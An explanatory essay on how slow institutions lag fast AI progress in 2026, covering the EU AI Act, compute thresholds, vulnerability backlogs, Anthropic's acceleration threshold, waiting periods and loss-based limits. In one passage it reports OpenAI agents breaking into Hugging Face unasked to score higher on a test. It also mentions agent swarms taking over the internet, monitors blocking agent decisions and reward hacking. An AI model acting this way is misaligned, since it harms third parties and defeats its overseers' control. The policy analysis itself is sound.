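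An institution's delay is the time its staff take to notice a change, decide what to do and act. Multiplying this delay by the pace multiplier gives the AI progress made in the meantime, measured in years at the old rate.

| Delay | Example | Progress at a multiplier of 2 | Progress at a multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks | METR's inspection of Anthropic | 5 months | 2 years |
| 1 year | Yearly review of a legal definition | 2 years | 10 years |
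| 3 years | A fairly quick law | 6 years | 30 years |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Slow institutions can delay the benefits of AI as well as protection from its risks. Amodei also wants agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

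### A law older than ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The draft mainly covered uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models. The act came into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and those for high-risk uses were due in August 2026.

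In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance weren't ready. The 16-month postponement alone is long enough for the time horizon to double nearly four times, a 13-fold rise. December 2027 is six years and eight months after the rules were first proposed.

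That delay matters more for rules that depend on a model's size, which go out of date much faster than a duty to check hiring software for bias. Such a duty makes sense however capable the software is.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. Compute is convenient for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as 机器之心 reported. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of those models may still exceed its threshold. For any that don't, the developer would not have to publish the report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model.

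The problem gets worse as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ about 15 months later. At threefold a year, it would take about 25 months. Both laws allow for this to some extent. The Commission can change its threshold without a new act and can designate models below it. California must review its definitions every year from 2027.

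### The backlog of software flaws

In software security, we can already measure how far people have fallen behind. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that over 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, so the number that defenders urgently need to fix has doubled too.

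Large companies can fix many flaws in their own code. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

AI has sped up the search for flaws in other people's code far more than the process of fixing them and installing the fixes. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In a critical review, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the total, though some of the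 other reports may be recent. For each flaw, a maintainer, who is often a volunteer, has to reproduce it, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it.

Replacing encryption takes even longer. A 2024 draft plan from NIST, the American standards agency, gave organisations until 2035 to stop using methods that a quantum computer could break. In December 2026, three US security bodies and eight technology companies urged a rapid change to newer methods in response to recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*.

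### The argument that adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions have much more time than these comparisons suggest. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes three stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. Society changes only at the last stage, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large effects to take decades.

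Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign them around many small motors instead of one steam engine. People have good reason to adopt new technology even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For example, hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and outside testers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

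Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that counting users exaggerates adoption. In one study, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Later figures support both sides. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. The number of users therefore grew by only about half in a year when the models improved unusually fast, so user growth doesn't keep pace with model improvement. Revenue is probably a better guide to how much people use AI, and in early 2026 it was growing eightfold on an annualised basis.

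The argument is weakest where few people need to adopt anything, as in an AI company, which can start using a new model as soon as it finishes training it. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August and contributed to more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Earlier in the year, Rodriguez notes, Claude had done almost none of that research from start to finish.

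AI can cause harm before it is widely adopted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher, though nobody had asked them to break in.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about schools, hospitals and most offices. Officials who oversee AI companies or computer security have much less time.

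### Rules triggered by measurements

An institution can save time by deciding in advance what it will do if AI reaches a certain level. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, points out that people with very different beliefs about AI progress can agree to such if-then commitments, because they require action only if AI reaches the threshold. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

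The threshold is usually a dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These rules work only if tests can reliably detect such an ability in a model.

Anthropic also has a threshold for the pace of progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company would meet it either by building a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by making two years' progress in one. The second route counts only if AI plausibly caused much of the speed-up and progress is likely to accelerate even more.

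In August 2026, Anthropic said its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. In late October, it warned in its filing for a stock market listing that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In documentation dated the day before, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold.

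It is still arguable whether Anthropic had already made two years' progress in one. METR's central estimate is almost exactly two years' progress per year, but its plausible range extends down to 1.3. METR considered it possible that Anthropic had reached that twofold pace by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded from the November report that it had.

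The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as what it observes, which matters because the evidence arrives late. The company's trend steepened in October 2025, but the announcement came 13 months later, even though the people who made it had all the data and had written the rule themselves. Thirteen months at twice the old pace equals more than two years of progress at the old pace. Not all of that time was delay, since AI was probably not the main cause of the speed-up at first. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had recommended that the company report more early-warning indicators. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report.

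Anthropic's policy defined in advance what would count as a dramatic speed-up, but left much of the response to be decided afterwards. Crossing the threshold doesn't trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from staff and AI systems. It also plans stronger security, systematic alignment assessments and better tests of its safeguards. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. When it announced that it had met the threshold, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

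### Slowing down the feedback loop

Another response is to slow AI down until institutions can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for this in September, citing the recent acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce those risks.

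On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which rejects a complete pause but proposes principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. They would also have to accept outside tests and resident evaluators, and the authorities could block models whose safeguards didn't match their abilities.

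The most direct attempt to slow the feedback loop is a waiting period. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and that a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

A 90-day wait would limit the loop to about four generations of models a year, however fast each one worked, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's published charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. If each had counted as a large improvement, the 90-day wait would have slowed the company, and the 14-day wait would have made little difference.

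How much delay a waiting period causes depends on how much the new model helps with research. If it makes research 10% faster than the old model did, going without it for 90 days sets research back about eight days. If it makes research twice as fast, the same wait sets research back 45 days. A fixed waiting period would therefore slow progress more as new models provide larger speedups.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check its 14-day rule. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but it had held back Mythos for four months earlier in the year, and its recent products came out on schedule. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research is continuing during the delay, although Anthropic is moving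 more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work.

### Limits on pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's systems for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he hopes there will eventually be a series of such limits.

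There may be little time to agree on the first milestone. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.7, and OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, the company would reach 0.7 around early February 2027 and 0.68 by late March. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

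Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he also worried developers could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it. His other concern was that a cap on pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed scoring can teach a model to pursue a high score for its own sake.

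*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also use the time below the limit to find better training methods. Once the limit rose, they might make a larger jump than if they had never stopped.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including scores after reinforcement learning, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a model helps build its successor. His objections are strong against using loss as the only limit, but weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which includes other measurements.

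Companies can compare their models' losses if they use the same test. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with the same method of splitting text into tokens, and got a loss of 0.819, according to Mowshowitz. But if each company used its own data, a shared limit would mean something different for each.

### How can rivals agree to slow down?

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took Anthropic's October filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own, apart from letting in evaluators. Anthropic's six-week delay went somewhat further than that.

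An agreement between the companies could solve the problem, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a good motive is not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected that justification.

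Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

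A law could slow every company down without requiring them to make an agreement with each other. But passing one takes time, and a slowdown is meant to make up for that kind of delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. The leading company has an interest in rules that make it harder for others to catch up, and that is a reason to have someone else write them.

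Competition with China also makes American companies less willing to slow down. Amodei argues that if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would slow down too if American companies did. If these estimates are right, the United States could probably keep its lead through a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, though the delay would recur with every generation of models.

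In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any US lead would seem large enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. If policymakers keep raising the requirement, a larger lead won't make them any more ready to slow down.

### Noticing changes sooner

All these rules work better if outsiders can see changes early. METR's inspection took 11 weeks, and its report came out a year after the trend had steepened. Evaluators based permanently at a company could watch the figures as they changed. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

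Anthropic, and later OpenAI, committed to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz argues that they have provided less than that, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even good access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much, since METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative.

Published measurements can fill part of the gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. The first could give the earliest warning, because AI has to do the research before a better model can raise benchmark scores. The 26% share that Claude led in August is an example of this first measurement.

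Anthropic studied oversight of more than 30,000 agents working at the same time. Its monitors blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Safety work received 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development in one week of July.

Anthropic calculated these figures itself but plans to have resident evaluators monitor them. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that compute is among the easiest to verify. However, compute figures would not show an acceleration that came mainly from better algorithms.

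Disclosure can also spread quickly once one company starts. OpenAI published its pretraining losses on 22 November, and Microsoft followed with its own figure. Mowshowitz had thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from publishing its losses before 14 December, but the company published them on 4 December.
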